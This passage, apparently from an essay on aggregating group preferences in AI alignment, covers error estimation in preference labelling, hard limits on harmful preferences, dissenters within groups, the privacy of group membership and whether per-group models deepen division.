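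This suggests that, in this experiment, finding the wrong labels matters more than deciding whose labels to correct. But the target group was random, so its members shared no distinctive taste for the model to learn. A real minority with unusual preferences might benefit more from priority.

WAPA could also overlook such a minority. Since people's real choices are unknown in advance, the method estimates errors by comparing one model's predictions with those of three others. Suppose all four models give a 90% probability that someone prefers x, but that person chooses y 90% of the time. The estimated squared error is 0.09, while the true one is 0.73. A person for whom every model predicts 50% has an estimated error of 0.25, so WAPA would select that person for questioning first. Reserving some questions for randomly chosen people would help expose mistakes that all the models share.

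### Preferences that harm other people

All of these rules are compatible with giving some preferences no weight. A group might want a model to insult its neighbours or help its members defraud them, and being small doesn't strengthen its claim. Bao, Huang and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) that hard limits on safety, legality and privacy should apply before any balancing of preferences. If harm is only one term in a weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score can cancel it out.

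They would also count as "legitimate stakeholders" any groups whose welfare or rights a decision materially affects, whether or not those groups use the system. In one of their examples, a hospital's compliance lead wants a quick briefing about a suspected data leak. The patients have a stake in the answer, but they would never appear in a dataset of the compliance lead's preferences.

Somebody has to define harm, and a majority could use the definition to exclude views it merely dislikes. This is a serious risk for religious and political minorities. A narrower test is whether satisfying a group's preference makes other people worse off. If each group can have its own model, giving the 20 the caveats they want in their own answers does not make anyone else worse off. A developer can reasonably give no weight to a wish that nobody else should get direct answers, because it is a demand about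 other people's answers. The test is less useful when everyone must share one model, because then every preference affects other people.

### Minorities inside groups and the privacy of membership

Giving a group more weight can harm dissenters within it. Suppose 12 of the 20 people in the smaller group want caveats, while the other eight agree with the 80 in the larger group that direct answers are better. Direct answers win 88 to 12 if each person has one vote, but only tie if each group casts one vote for what its majority wants. The eight then lose a clear victory because the developer put them in a group whose majority they oppose. Membership in a declared group is also a weak predictor of what one person wants.

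Defenders of group weights can reply that developers should draw better groups rather than abandon them, but smaller groups each have less data, and every new group has its own dissenters. It seems better to use each person's own choices where they exist and to let people leave a group that doesn't suit them. A developer can also recalculate the result with several plausible sets of boundaries. The dispute over boundaries matters little if the same answer wins each time; otherwise, the developer should disclose that the result depends on the boundaries and defend the ones chosen.

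Records of people's religion, ethnicity or sexuality can leak, and a government or employer might demand them. Using latent groups reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because being in a cluster of people who ask for religious caveats may reveal someone's religion even without a label. But without records of group membership, nobody can check whether a group is badly served. In Collective Constitutional AI, for instance, the votes of Black and White participants couldn't be compared because data on race was missing.

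One compromise is to ask only a small panel of volunteers for sensitive information, use it to audit the model, and keep it separate from the training data. The audit can show that the model serves a group badly on average, but it can't identify which other users belong to that group, so any remedy would have to rely on other users' choices or feedback.

### Whether separate models entrench division

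Giving groups their own models would avoid most of the dispute over how much each group counts, but critics worry that it would deepen the divisions between them. Halpern and colleagues note that even personalisation for individuals can narrow the information people see. A model for each political party could do this on a large scale, and each model's users might never see a good argument from the other side.

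The concern is much weaker for matters of style. Giving caveats to people who like them is unlikely to turn them into a political faction. For contested public questions, a developer could require every model to present the main opposing views and let users see how the other models would answer. The models could also share a set of rules that have support across groups, and group-aware consensus is a good way to find such rules.

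A single shared model can also keep people apart if it gives every group equal weight. If two of four groups settle their differences and merge, their combined weight falls from a half to a third, so their leaders have a reason to keep them apart. With separate models, the same two groups could merge without losing influence.
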